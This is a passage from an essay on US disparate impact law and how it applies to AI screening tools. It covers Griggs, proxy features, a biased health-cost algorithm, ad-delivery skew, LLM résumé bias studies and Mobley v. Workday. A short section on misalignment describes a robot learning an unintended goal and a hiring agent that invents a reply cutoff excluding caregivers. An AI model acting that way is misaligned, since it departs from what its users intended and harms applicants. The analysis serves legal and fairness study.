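# Disparate Impact Law and Liability for AI Harms That No One Intended

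## What disparate impact law is and how it came about

Disparate impact is a doctrine of United States anti-discrimination law. It makes an employer, landlord or lender liable when a neutral practice has an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group, such as people of one race or sex. The plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone intended the effect. Federal agencies and courts developed the doctrine in the late 1960s and the 1970s, mostly in disputes over written tests and diploma requirements for jobs, and Congress wrote it into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991. It has been controversial from the start. Employers and lenders now use software to help screen applicants, which gives the doctrine new importance because software has no intentions for a plaintiff to prove.

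The more familiar wrong is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait and requires proof of intent. A warehouse manager who throws out every application from a woman commits it. If the manager instead hires only people who can lift 100 pounds, everyone faces the same rule, but more women than men will fail it. *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), by the law firm Parsons Behle, uses a similar lifting rule as its example of disparate impact, which is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it. The rule is probably lawful if the job consists of moving 100-pound crates. If the heaviest crate weighs 40 pounds, the rule excludes women unnecessarily, and the manager's good faith is no defense.

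Both kinds of claim arise under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. The 1964 text did not mention disparate impact, which entered the law later through a case about a power company.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Before the Civil Rights Act, the Duke Power Company discriminated openly. It kept Black employees in its labor department, where, according to Quimbee's case brief *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, the best-paid worker earned less than the worst-paid worker anywhere else in the company. In 1955 it began to require a high school diploma for every department except labor, and on the day Title VII took effect it added a written test.

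A group of Black employees sued over both requirements. The Court of Appeals found that the company had adopted them without intending to discriminate. There was some evidence for this, since the company paid two thirds of the tuition for employees who went back for high school training. In 1971 the Supreme Court did not overturn that finding, but it still ruled unanimously for the employees.

In Teaching American History's edition of *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the diploma and test requirements disqualified Black applicants at "a substantially higher rate" than white ones. He attributed the gap to the inferior education that Black people had received in segregated schools. He also found little justification for the requirements. Duke Power had not meaningfully studied whether a diploma or a test score was related to job performance. A vice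 president testified that the company had judged the requirements would generally improve the workforce, but employees with neither credential were performing satisfactorily and winning promotion in the departments where the requirements now applied.

Burger wrote that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem employment procedures" that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. In his reading, Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

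Duke Power had a respectable argument from the text, because Congress had expressly allowed employers to use any professionally developed ability test that was not "designed, intended or used to discriminate." But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had issued guidelines that interpreted this permission to cover only job-related tests, and the Court deferred to the agency.

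The remedy was narrow. The Court reversed the part of the judgment that the employees had appealed, so the company could not keep using the two requirements for these jobs without showing that they were related to the work. The Court did not order a quota, and it allowed tests that "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract."

Critics have argued ever since that the Court invented this liability. Morenoff (2026) makes the historical case in *Title VII's Classification Bar*. In early 1964, while the Senate was debating the bill, an Illinois official ruled that Motorola could not use an aptitude test because fewer Black than white applicants passed it. By Morenoff's account, no senator defended the ruling, and the bill stalled for weeks over fears that a federal official might do the same. Senator Everett Dirksen ended the delay with amendments, one of which allowed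 courts to grant relief only if an employer had "intentionally" engaged in an unlawful practice.

This argument is fairly strong as history, and some defenders of the doctrine grant much of it. Primus (2003), in *Equal Protection and Disparate Impact*, a study sympathetic to the doctrine, considers it unlikely that the 1964 coalition would have endorsed disparate impact, and credits the EEOC and the courts more than Congress with creating it. But Congress amended the law in 1991. Morenoff answers that the amendments never changed the words that define what employers may not do. They did, however, add a subsection, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, that sets out when a plaintiff has established "an unlawful employment practice based on disparate impact." That is hard to reconcile with Morenoff's answer, because legislatures do not usually write rules of proof for a wrong they think does not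 exist.

### Why the Constitution is different

*The Constitutionalization of Disparate Impact* recounts that, in the years after *Griggs*, many courts read the Constitution as applying the same rule to government. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Washington v. Davis* (1976).

The dispute concerned Test 21, an 80-point test of vocabulary, reading and verbal ability that the federal government used widely. Washington's police department required recruits to score at least 40, and Black candidates failed at four times the white rate. Two rejected applicants challenged the test under the Constitution and two statutes, but the motion that reached the Supreme Court rested on the Constitution alone. Title VII did not cover federal employees when the suit began, and the applicants never added a Title VII claim, even after Congress extended the law to government employees in 1972. They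 did not allege that anyone had meant to exclude them. The department had been actively recruiting Black officers, and 44 percent of its recent recruits were Black.

The Court of Appeals applied *Griggs*, treated the absence of intent as irrelevant, and found for the applicants. The Supreme Court reversed. The majority held that an official act violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection only if it reflects a racially discriminatory purpose. The justices doubted that a neutral test denied anyone equal protection merely because more people of one race failed it. They also worried that the opposite rule would reach too far, since many taxes, welfare rules and licensing requirements burden the poor, and so the average Black household, more than richer white households.

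Unequal effects still count as evidence of purpose. A court may infer purpose from a disparity so extreme that it is "very difficult to explain on nonracial grounds." Under Title VII, by contrast, the majority said that a plaintiff need not prove purpose, and that an employer cannot avoid liability by offering "some rational basis" for the practice. The majority left it to legislatures to decide whether to extend that stricter standard to other areas.

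The department would have won under the stricter standard too. A study had linked scores on Test 21 to success in the police training course, and the Court thought that link was enough.

So in American discrimination law, liability for effects exists only where a statute, or a regulation under one, creates it. If a public agency uses software to score people in a field no such statute covers, it is liable for discrimination only if its officials intended to discriminate.

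### The order of proof

Disparate impact cases use burden shifting. The duty to produce evidence or to persuade passes between the two sides in a fixed order. *Griggs* contained the first two stages, and the Court added the third within a few years. Under Title VII, the order is now as follows.

1. The plaintiff identifies a particular employment practice and proves that it causes a disparate impact. This is the prima facie case, the showing a plaintiff must make before the defendant has to justify anything.
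2. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." If it fails, it loses.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller unequal effect, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative.

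In the warehouse example, the women who applied would show that the lifting rule, rather than another part of the hiring process, caused the gap. The manager would defend the rule by showing how much the crates weigh. The women might then argue that workers could move the crates with a hand truck.

The Supreme Court and Congress have disagreed about who has to persuade the court at the second stage. In 1989, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a case about an Alaska salmon cannery, the Court required the employer only to produce some evidence of a business reason. The plaintiff then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress overrode that part of the decision in 1991 and put the burden of persuasion on the employer. It kept the requirement that plaintiffs tie the disparity to a specific practice, but it made an exception, decades before anyone had to take apart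 a machine-learning model. If a plaintiff can show that the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis," the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

### The main statutes

Five federal statutes account for most of the law, and they do not all reach effects in the same way.

- **Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964** covers employment and protects against discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin. It is the only one of the five whose text lays out the stages of proof.
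- **The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967** protects workers aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it in 2005, with an easier defense for employers than Title VII offers.
- **The Fair Housing Act of 1968** covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. The Court recognized disparate impact claims under it in 2015, in the *Inclusive Communities* case, while warning against liability based on a statistical disparity alone.
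- **The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974** covers lending of all kinds. The Manhattan Institute's *Fight Bias and Legalize Meritocracy* describes it as a buttress to the housing act's ban on discrimination in mortgages. Its text contains no express effects test, and disparate impact claims under it have leaned heavily on regulation.
- **Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964** covers programs that receive federal money, which takes in nearly every college. The Supreme Court has confined the statute itself to intentional discrimination. Agency regulations supplied the effects rule, and the Justice Department withdrew its own in December 2025.

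### What the doctrine is for

Neither *Griggs* nor the 1991 amendments settled why the law should punish an effect that nobody intended. Primus describes the statute as written by people who did not agree on its rationale. Most disputes over how to apply the test stem from three main accounts of that rationale.

One account is that disparate impact law exposes hidden intent. Employers who discriminate deliberately rarely admit it, so the law presumes a discriminatory motive from a pattern of unequal results and lets the employer rebut the presumption with a good business reason. A court can then stop the practice without calling anyone a racist. This is now the official view of the federal executive branch. The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the branch its legal advice, advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the doctrine is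 constitutional only as a way to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination. The office argues that any broader liability pushes employers to make decisions by race to keep results even across racial groups.

*Griggs* itself is hard to reconcile with this account, because the Court imposed liability after accepting that there was no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that this finding was doubtful, given the company's segregated jobs and when it introduced the test. That may be right, but the justices did not base their decision on that doubt. The statute also fits the account poorly. As Primus points out, business necessity is no defense to intentional discrimination, and a plaintiff who proves only disparate impact cannot recover damages. Congress seems to have had two different wrongs in mind, though the lack of damages also suggests that it took the unintended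 one less seriously.

On a second account, the law targets arbitrary barriers, whatever the reason they exist. This account best fits the wording of *Griggs*, in which Burger wrote that the law requires the removal of "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment." In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson defend the doctrine in these terms against the Office of Legal Counsel. They deny that the doctrine requires racial proportionality, and they note that the office's opinions do not bind courts. The account is incomplete, however, because an employer may use a pointless hiring rule if it excludes every group equally. The arbitrariness of a barrier therefore does not explain why the law intervenes only when race, sex or another protected trait is involved.

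The third account justifies disparate impact law as a response to past discrimination. Owen Fiss's *The Accumulation of Disadvantages* presents *Griggs* as a ruling about schools as much as jobs. The state had given Black children a worse education, and employers who required what a good education provides in turn disadvantaged them at work. Burger made a similar point when he wrote that neutral practices may not "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination in place, but he denied that the Act entitled anyone to a job merely for having suffered discrimination before. Primus accordingly distinguishes an ambitious version of this account, which aims to integrate the workplace, from a modest one, which undoes inherited hierarchy only where the practice sustaining it has no business justification.

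The three accounts often lead to the same verdict when the decision-maker is a human personnel manager, but they lead to different verdicts when the decision-maker has no motive to hide. For example, a developer might train a program to rank job applicants using twenty years of a company's hiring decisions, and the program might rank women lower than men.

If the purpose of disparate impact law is to uncover hidden intent, the program has none, so the inquiry turns to the people who bought it. If they chose it in good faith, the case probably fails, unless they learned of an equally good program with a smaller gap and refused to switch. If the purpose is to remove arbitrary barriers, the buyers' good faith is irrelevant, and the test is whether the ranking is related to job performance. A program that nobody has checked is in much the same position as Duke Power's diploma rule. The third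 account gives the most reason to suspect the program, because it may have learned how to rank applicants from years when the company did not want women. Under the ambitious version of that account, even an accurate ranking could be part of the problem.

The second account seems to best describe the law that Congress and the Court made, with the third explaining whom that law protects. The second also applies most naturally to machines, because it never depended on a state of mind. But the courts developed it for exams with fixed questions and a pass mark, where the employer could at least say what the exam was supposed to measure. An optimizing system, such as a trained prediction model or an AI agent, is software that searches for the outputs that score best on a stated target. Its developer may be unable to say why it produces one output rather than another. Can a legal test developed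 for hiring exams be used to judge the harms such systems cause, in hiring or elsewhere?

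## How an optimizing system produces a harm nobody chose

Software, rather than a person, sets the rules inside a trained prediction model. A developer collects records of past cases, such as employees' files, and picks one column, called the label, for the model to predict. The label might be how long each employee stayed. Training software then tries many ways of combining the other columns, called features, and keeps the combination whose predictions come closest to the label. The software measures only how close the predictions are, so it does not flag a combination that ranks women below men.

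### Five routes to an unequal effect

The standard account, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, describes five ways a model can disadvantage a protected group without anyone intending it. Barocas and Selbst had given the EEOC a shorter version in 2015, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, with examples from hiring.

The harm can start with the choice of target. An employer wants "good" workers, but software can only predict something measurable, so someone has to decide what "good" means. A call center might choose calls handled per hour or months on the job. If women at that company leave sooner than men, perhaps because of its shift patterns, software that predicts months on the job will rank women lower, while software that predicts calls per hour may not. Reasonable people can disagree about which measure to use, and none of them may notice how the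 choice affects women.

Biased labels are a separate problem. Suppose an employer has always turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions will rank such graduates low, because its training counts every past decision as correct. Similarly, if supervisors have given disabled workers poor ratings for good work, a model trained on those ratings will rank disabled workers low.

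Unrepresentative data can skew a model even if every label is fair. Barocas and Selbst give the example of a company with few older employees. If the good older employees have different credentials from the good younger ones, the model will mostly learn to recognize good younger employees.

Coarse features cause similar errors. Employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's college, which may reveal little about skill. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious colleges at lower rates, so a model that relies on reputation will overlook more of the capable applicants in those groups. More detailed information would help, but unlike the college's name, it costs money.

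The last route is the proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something else, here race. Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because American cities are racially segregated, that distance can also indicate race. Evolv dropped it from the model, but other companies kept it.

Biased labels, thin samples and coarse features all make a model worse at finding good workers, so an employer has a business reason to fix them. Commuting distance is a harder case because it does help predict who will quit. Barocas and Selbst call models that use such predictors "too good," and they see "no obvious way" to decide how strong a correlation with race has to be to cause concern.

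### Why deleting the race column does not help

Removing race from the data can fail to solve the problem, as an invented example shows. A company has records of 200 past applicants, 100 white and 100 Black, all equally qualified. Its hiring manager was prejudiced and hired 60 percent of the white applicants and 30 percent of the Black ones. He ignored where people lived, but the city is segregated, so the records look like this.

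| District | White applicants | White hires | Black applicants | Black hires | Hiring rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 48 | 20 | 6 | 54% |
| South | 20 | 12 | 80 | 24 | 36% |

The company deletes the race column and trains a model to predict whom the manager would have hired. Since the applicants are equally qualified, district is the only useful feature left. The manager hired 54 percent of northern applicants and 36 percent of southern ones, so the model ranks everyone from the north above everyone from the south.

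Now 200 new applicants arrive with the same mix of race and address, and the company interviews the top half, who are the 100 northerners. They include 80 of the 100 white applicants and 20 of the 100 Black applicants. The manager's selection rate, the share of a group's applicants he chose, was twice as high for white people as for Black people. Under the model, which contains no information labeled as race, it is four times as high. The gap has grown because the company applied a strict cutoff to a modest difference in predicted hiring rates. The 20 white applicants from the south also get no interview.

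Deleting the district column would fix this toy case. Real files also contain schools, former employers, hobbies and gaps in work history, and a model can infer much the same information from those. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. Barocas (2019) notes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that accurate decisions often depend on factors that correlate with protected traits, so an employer who deleted every such factor might have little left to predict with. Without the race column, the company would also find it harder to notice the 80 and the 20.

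### A health program that predicted cost

The best-documented real case comes from medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers can rarely inspect commercial software, but this team had the program's inputs, scores and target, and knew what later happened to the patients.

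The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the extra help, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The program did not use race as an input, but at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

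The cause was the label the developer had trained the program to predict, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely reasons, including poorer access to care, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how sick Black patients were.

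To confirm this, the team trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. The table shows the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black share of top group | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
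| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A hospital could have defended any of the three labels as a measure of who would benefit from the extra help. Cost was a reasonable choice, since the help was partly meant to save money and the rest of the industry predicted cost too. But the choice of label changed the number of Black patients at the top of the list by nearly a factor of two.

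Human review did little to correct the problem. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked the patients in each band with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84 percent. Someone has to suspect a label first, but confirming that it is bad may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients.

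### Job ads that no one aimed at men

In the health case, a developer picked the wrong target. Online advertising can produce a similar result even if the advertiser does everything right, because other companies' bids affect who sees the ad. An advertiser writes an ad, chooses an audience and sets a budget. When someone in that audience opens a page with space for an ad, the platform runs an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person.

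Lambrecht and Tucker (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, analyzed a field test of an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and math that ran in 190 countries. The ad was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the gap to price. Advertisers prize young women as an audience, so showing them an ad costs more. Software that buys the most views for the money will therefore show the ad to more men, even if it isn't programmed to favor men for these careers.

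Ali, Korolova and colleagues found the same price effect on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They ran identical ads with different budgets, and the audience was more than 55 percent men at the lowest budgets and less than 45 percent at high ones. They also found a second cause. Facebook's auction considered each ad's predicted relevance to each user, and those predictions followed stereotypes.

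The team advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different photographs. All the ads ran for the same 24 hours, with the same target audience and bidding strategy, and Facebook optimized them for clicks. In the most extreme cases, lumber job ads reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, supermarket cashier ads reached one that was 85 percent female, and taxi job ads reached one that was 75 percent Black. Competition from other advertisers cannot explain these differences, because it was the same for all the ads.

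A further experiment showed that the sorting did not depend on users' reactions. The researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a blank white square. With all US users as the target audience, the people who received the masculine pictures were still about 60 percent men, and those who received the feminine ones about 45 percent men, as with the visible versions. Facebook was evidently classifying the images automatically and using the results to choose who saw each ad.

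Ali and colleagues tested only their own ads, so they cannot generalize to all job ads, and they do not claim that every skewed audience is wrongful. Few people would object if cosmetics ads reached mostly women. Jobs and housing are different because the law protects access to them. The Justice Department later settled a case with Facebook's parent company, Meta, over how it delivered housing ads.

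### Language models that read résumés

Many employers can now give résumés to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and then trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The employer types an instruction, such as a request to pick candidates for interview, instead of choosing a label, and any bias comes from training done long before. Researchers have tested these models with pairs of résumés that differ only in signs of race or gender, a method economists developed to test human recruiters.

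Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles each, matched to real entry-level job postings. Each pair had one profile with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. For each profile, the model answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white names, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found at 108 large American companies. Every newer model either showed no significant gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender bias favored women.

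Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later rounds of training reversed the gap. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their comparison includes only one model from the older generation.

A model that looks fair in a simple test can also look unfair in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told several models not to discriminate and found almost no racial or gender gap. They then kept those instructions and added details that a real employer might include. With a description of Meta from its careers page in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of applicants. Across all the tests,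 the gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black and female candidates.

Removing names did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership in an alumni network, either at a historically Black college or at a mostly white university of similar standing. The models tended to favor the résumés that listed the historically Black college. There was no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning for the biased decisions, so it contained no evidence of hidden intent. The researchers confirmed this for one model by checking 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender.

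The direction of bias also depends on what the employer asks the model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had twelve versions, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave men a higher average estimate, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. Some of this gap comes from the study's design, because the male versions also contained words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic." In a smaller test with otherwise identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

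Even the wording of a job posting can affect how a model scores candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that postings with assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered the scores of female candidates. The effect size was 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Postings with coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-white candidates by more, with effects of 0.65 to 0.76. These figures probably overstate the effect in practice, because the main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's race or gender, which most résumés do not have. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that adding just a name could raise or lower a score, depending on the model and the résumé.

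None of these studies tested the strongest models on sale in late 2026, so the exact numbers will become outdated. The more useful finding is that a new prompt or question may change the result, so an employer cannot infer from a published test of a model how its own system using that model treats applicants. Paired tests also miss part of what disparate impact law covers. They detect whether a model reacts to signs of race or gender on otherwise equal résumés, but real applicants also differ in addresses, schools and work histories. A model that ignored names could still sort applicants by district, like the one described earlier.

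### A wrong target compared with misalignment

The health program accurately ranked patients by expected spending, as it was designed to do. The mistake was using spending as the target. AI researchers call this a misspecified objective, meaning that a system correctly optimizes its stated target but the target differs from its designers' goal. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes this case in nearly those terms, as "a misalignment between target and proxy," and argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the program.

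When designers want something that is hard to measure, they substitute something that usually goes along with it. Medical spending, for example, can stand in for sickness because sick people generally cost more to treat. The harm falls on people whose medical spending doesn't reflect how sick they are. A more capable system does not help them, because it only predicts spending more accurately. Many of the worries about powerful AI have this same structure, with higher stakes.

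But misalignment and disparate impact only partly overlap. Misaligned behavior is conduct by an AI system that departs from what its developers and users want. An employer that uses commuting distance to predict who will quit may get exactly what it wants from the system, even though the system harms people who live far away. The system is aligned with its user, but using it may still be illegal. Liability limited to misaligned behavior would not cover such cases.

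The comparison also fails in the other direction, because an AI agent, software that takes a series of actions to complete a task, may learn a goal that no one specified. Suppose a developer trains a warehouse robot to drive to its charging station and rewards it only when it arrives. Every station in the training warehouse is green. In a new warehouse with gray stations, the robot drives to a green trash bin and stops there. The developer's target was correct, but the training data fitted two goals equally well and the robot learned the wrong one. This problem is more like unrepresentative data than a bad label, so changing the label, which worked well for the health program, would not fix it.

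Agents can also choose actions that no one anticipated. The health program could only produce a score, so an auditor knew where to look for mistakes. An agent told to fill a vacancy might write the ad, decide where to post it, message candidates and stop writing to those who take more than a day to reply. The one-day cutoff could exclude people who care for children or work double shifts. No one would have written that rule down, and the agent might not apply it the next time.

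## Identifying the practice and the responsible party

A plaintiff in a disparate impact case begins by naming a particular practice. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as published by the EEOC, requires a plaintiff who challenges several practices to show that each one causes a disparity. A company does not break the law merely because the demographics of its staff differ greatly from those of its city. The difference might come from a test, where the company advertises, or who wants the work.

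Under the rule, an employer that proves a specific practice does not cause the disparity need not justify that practice, even if it serves no purpose. Congress made an exception in 1991 that lets a plaintiff challenge the whole decision process at once, but only if the plaintiff persuades the court that its elements cannot be separated.

### A fair total does not excuse an unfair stage

Hiring usually happens in stages, and a later stage can hide the effect of an earlier one. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A Connecticut agency had provisionally promoted several Black employees, including Winnie Teal, to supervisor. They had to pass a written exam to keep the posts, and they sued after failing it. About a month before trial, the state promoted people from the list of those who had passed. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations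 and seniority, and took steps to ensure that a significant number of the new supervisors were from minorities. The table combines the court's figures with the Cato Institute's count of promotions.

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Won promotion | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |

The state argued that Black candidates had done better than white candidates overall, so no one had a valid claim. Justice William Brennan, writing for a five-justice majority, disagreed. He wrote that the statute protects "any individual" from losing opportunities, and that promoting other Black employees did not compensate those excluded by the exam. The state could still win, but only by showing that the exam measured skills a supervisor needs.

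In dissent, Justice Lewis Powell accused the majority of inconsistency. The plaintiffs had proved their case with group statistics from the exam, so he thought the state should be able to answer with group statistics from the whole process. He also predicted that employers would drop their tests or turn to quotas. His point about consistency has some force, but the two sets of figures describe different people. Candidates who failed the exam could not be promoted, so the state's later efforts could not help them.

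An employer whose software rejects too many older applicants therefore cannot defend it by hiring fairly from those who remain. The employer also cannot avoid a disparate impact claim by having a person make the final choice. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied disparate impact to subjective decisions, partly because an employer could otherwise avoid the doctrine by adding a brief interview to a test while giving the test almost as much weight as before. *Teal*, however, concerned a pass-fail barrier. If recruiters see a score but read every application, a plaintiff will find it harder to show that the score kept anyone out.

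### What counts as the practice in a trained model

Duke Power's employees could easily name the practice they were challenging. But a plaintiff challenging a trained model has at least five possible practices to choose from, and can lose a good case by choosing the wrong one.

A single feature is the closest match to Duke Power's diploma rule. In the invented company described earlier, whose model ranked northern applicants above southern ones, the plaintiffs could name the applicant's district. That would be precise, and the company would know what to remove. But suppose the files also list each applicant's high school, and each school takes students from only one district. If the company deletes either feature, the model can use the other. The gap would close only if the company deleted both, so testing the features one at a time would identify neither as the cause, and the company would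 not have to justify either.

Plaintiffs avoid that problem if they challenge the score, which combines all the features. The score resembles the mark on a written exam, and in *Teal* the Court treated the exam as one practice without asking which questions caused the gap. The weakness of this approach is that applicants are not rejected by the score alone. If the company interviewed all 200 applicants, nobody would lose an interview because of the biased ranking.

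Applicants lose out at the cutoff. The company interviewed the top 100 applicants, who included 80 percent of the white applicants and 20 percent of the Black ones. If it had interviewed 150, it would have taken all the northerners and a random half of the southerners, and the rates would have been 90 and 60 percent. Interviewing more people would therefore have narrowed the gap, but a plaintiff who challenges only the cutoff may win a more generous one and leave the ranking unchanged. The developer may also escape liability, since employers often set the cutoff themselves.

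The real source of a disparity may be the model's training target. In the health program that predicted medical costs, researchers changed only the target and nearly doubled the Black share of the patients ranked highest. But a rejected applicant rarely knows what a model's developer trained it to predict. When an employer gives résumés to a general-purpose language model, there may be no hiring target to identify.

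The remaining option is to treat the decision to use the tool as the challenged practice. This is the easiest practice for an outsider to name, and it covers any mixture of features, targets and cutoffs. Its breadth is also a drawback, because a plaintiff may lump together products that work differently, and a court that finds against "the tool" still doesn't know what to change.

In most cases, the best definition of the practice is probably the score together with whatever turns it into a decision, such as a cutoff or a recruiter's habit of opening only the top files, because these sort the applicants. The features and the target help explain the result, and they become important once the employer has to justify the practice or consider alternatives. This definition also makes the exception for inseparable elements less important, though the exception remains useful when an employer has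 blended several tools and kept poor records of how it used them.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main test of whether a developer can be liable is a case in federal court in San Francisco against Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without getting one. He says that one job required the same qualifications as the contract job he was already doing at Hewlett Packard, and that he applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50.

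Mobley sued only Workday, not the employers, in February 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. The law firm Proskauer notes that he had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a combination. This left unclear what the practice was and who was responsible for it.

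#### The vendor as an agent

On July 12, 2024, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate impact claims in the new complaint proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation.

Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination use similar words. Workday argued that this wording makes employers liable for their agents but doesn't make the agents themselves liable. Lin held that an outside company is liable if an employer has given it a job that employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés.

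Lin limited this rule to software that takes part in the decision. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, neither the maker of the spreadsheet software nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is the employer's agent. Workday's software allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. But she dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself.

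To show why agents should be liable, Lin imagined a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using the tool do not know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally, and without agent liability nobody would be liable. The argument works well for intentional discrimination claims but is weaker for disparate impact, because an employer can be liable for the effects of a tool it does not understand. In those cases agent liability adds a second defendant, which is still useful because Mobley would otherwise have had to sue dozens of employers over software that few of them could rewrite.

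Lin accepted a broad description of the practice, the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants. Workday objected that the tools varied from one employer to the next. She answered that rejections by so many employers in different industries made a common component plausible. Mobley also claimed intentional discrimination, arguing that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but under that circuit's law, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Lin dismissed those claims, which left disparate impact as the only basis for his federal case.

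Lin did not fully resolve one difficulty with the agency theory. Under the general law of agency, an agent acts subject to the control of the person it works for, but employers cannot inspect or direct a vendor's secret decision rules. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends the ruling by distinguishing the right to control from the exercise of that right. An employer can switch off Workday's features, change their settings, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract, and Chang considers these powers enough to meet the control requirement.

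It may be enough, but Lin's own reasoning complicates the point. An earlier appeals court decision had refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents, partly because their employers already controlled them closely. Lin distinguished Workday because its customers allegedly did not control it as tightly. When employers have less control, holding the vendor liable is more useful, but it is also harder to call the vendor their agent. Chang's argument has the advantage of resting on the statute's text and common law rather than on guidance the EEOC has since withdrawn.

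#### One policy or thousands
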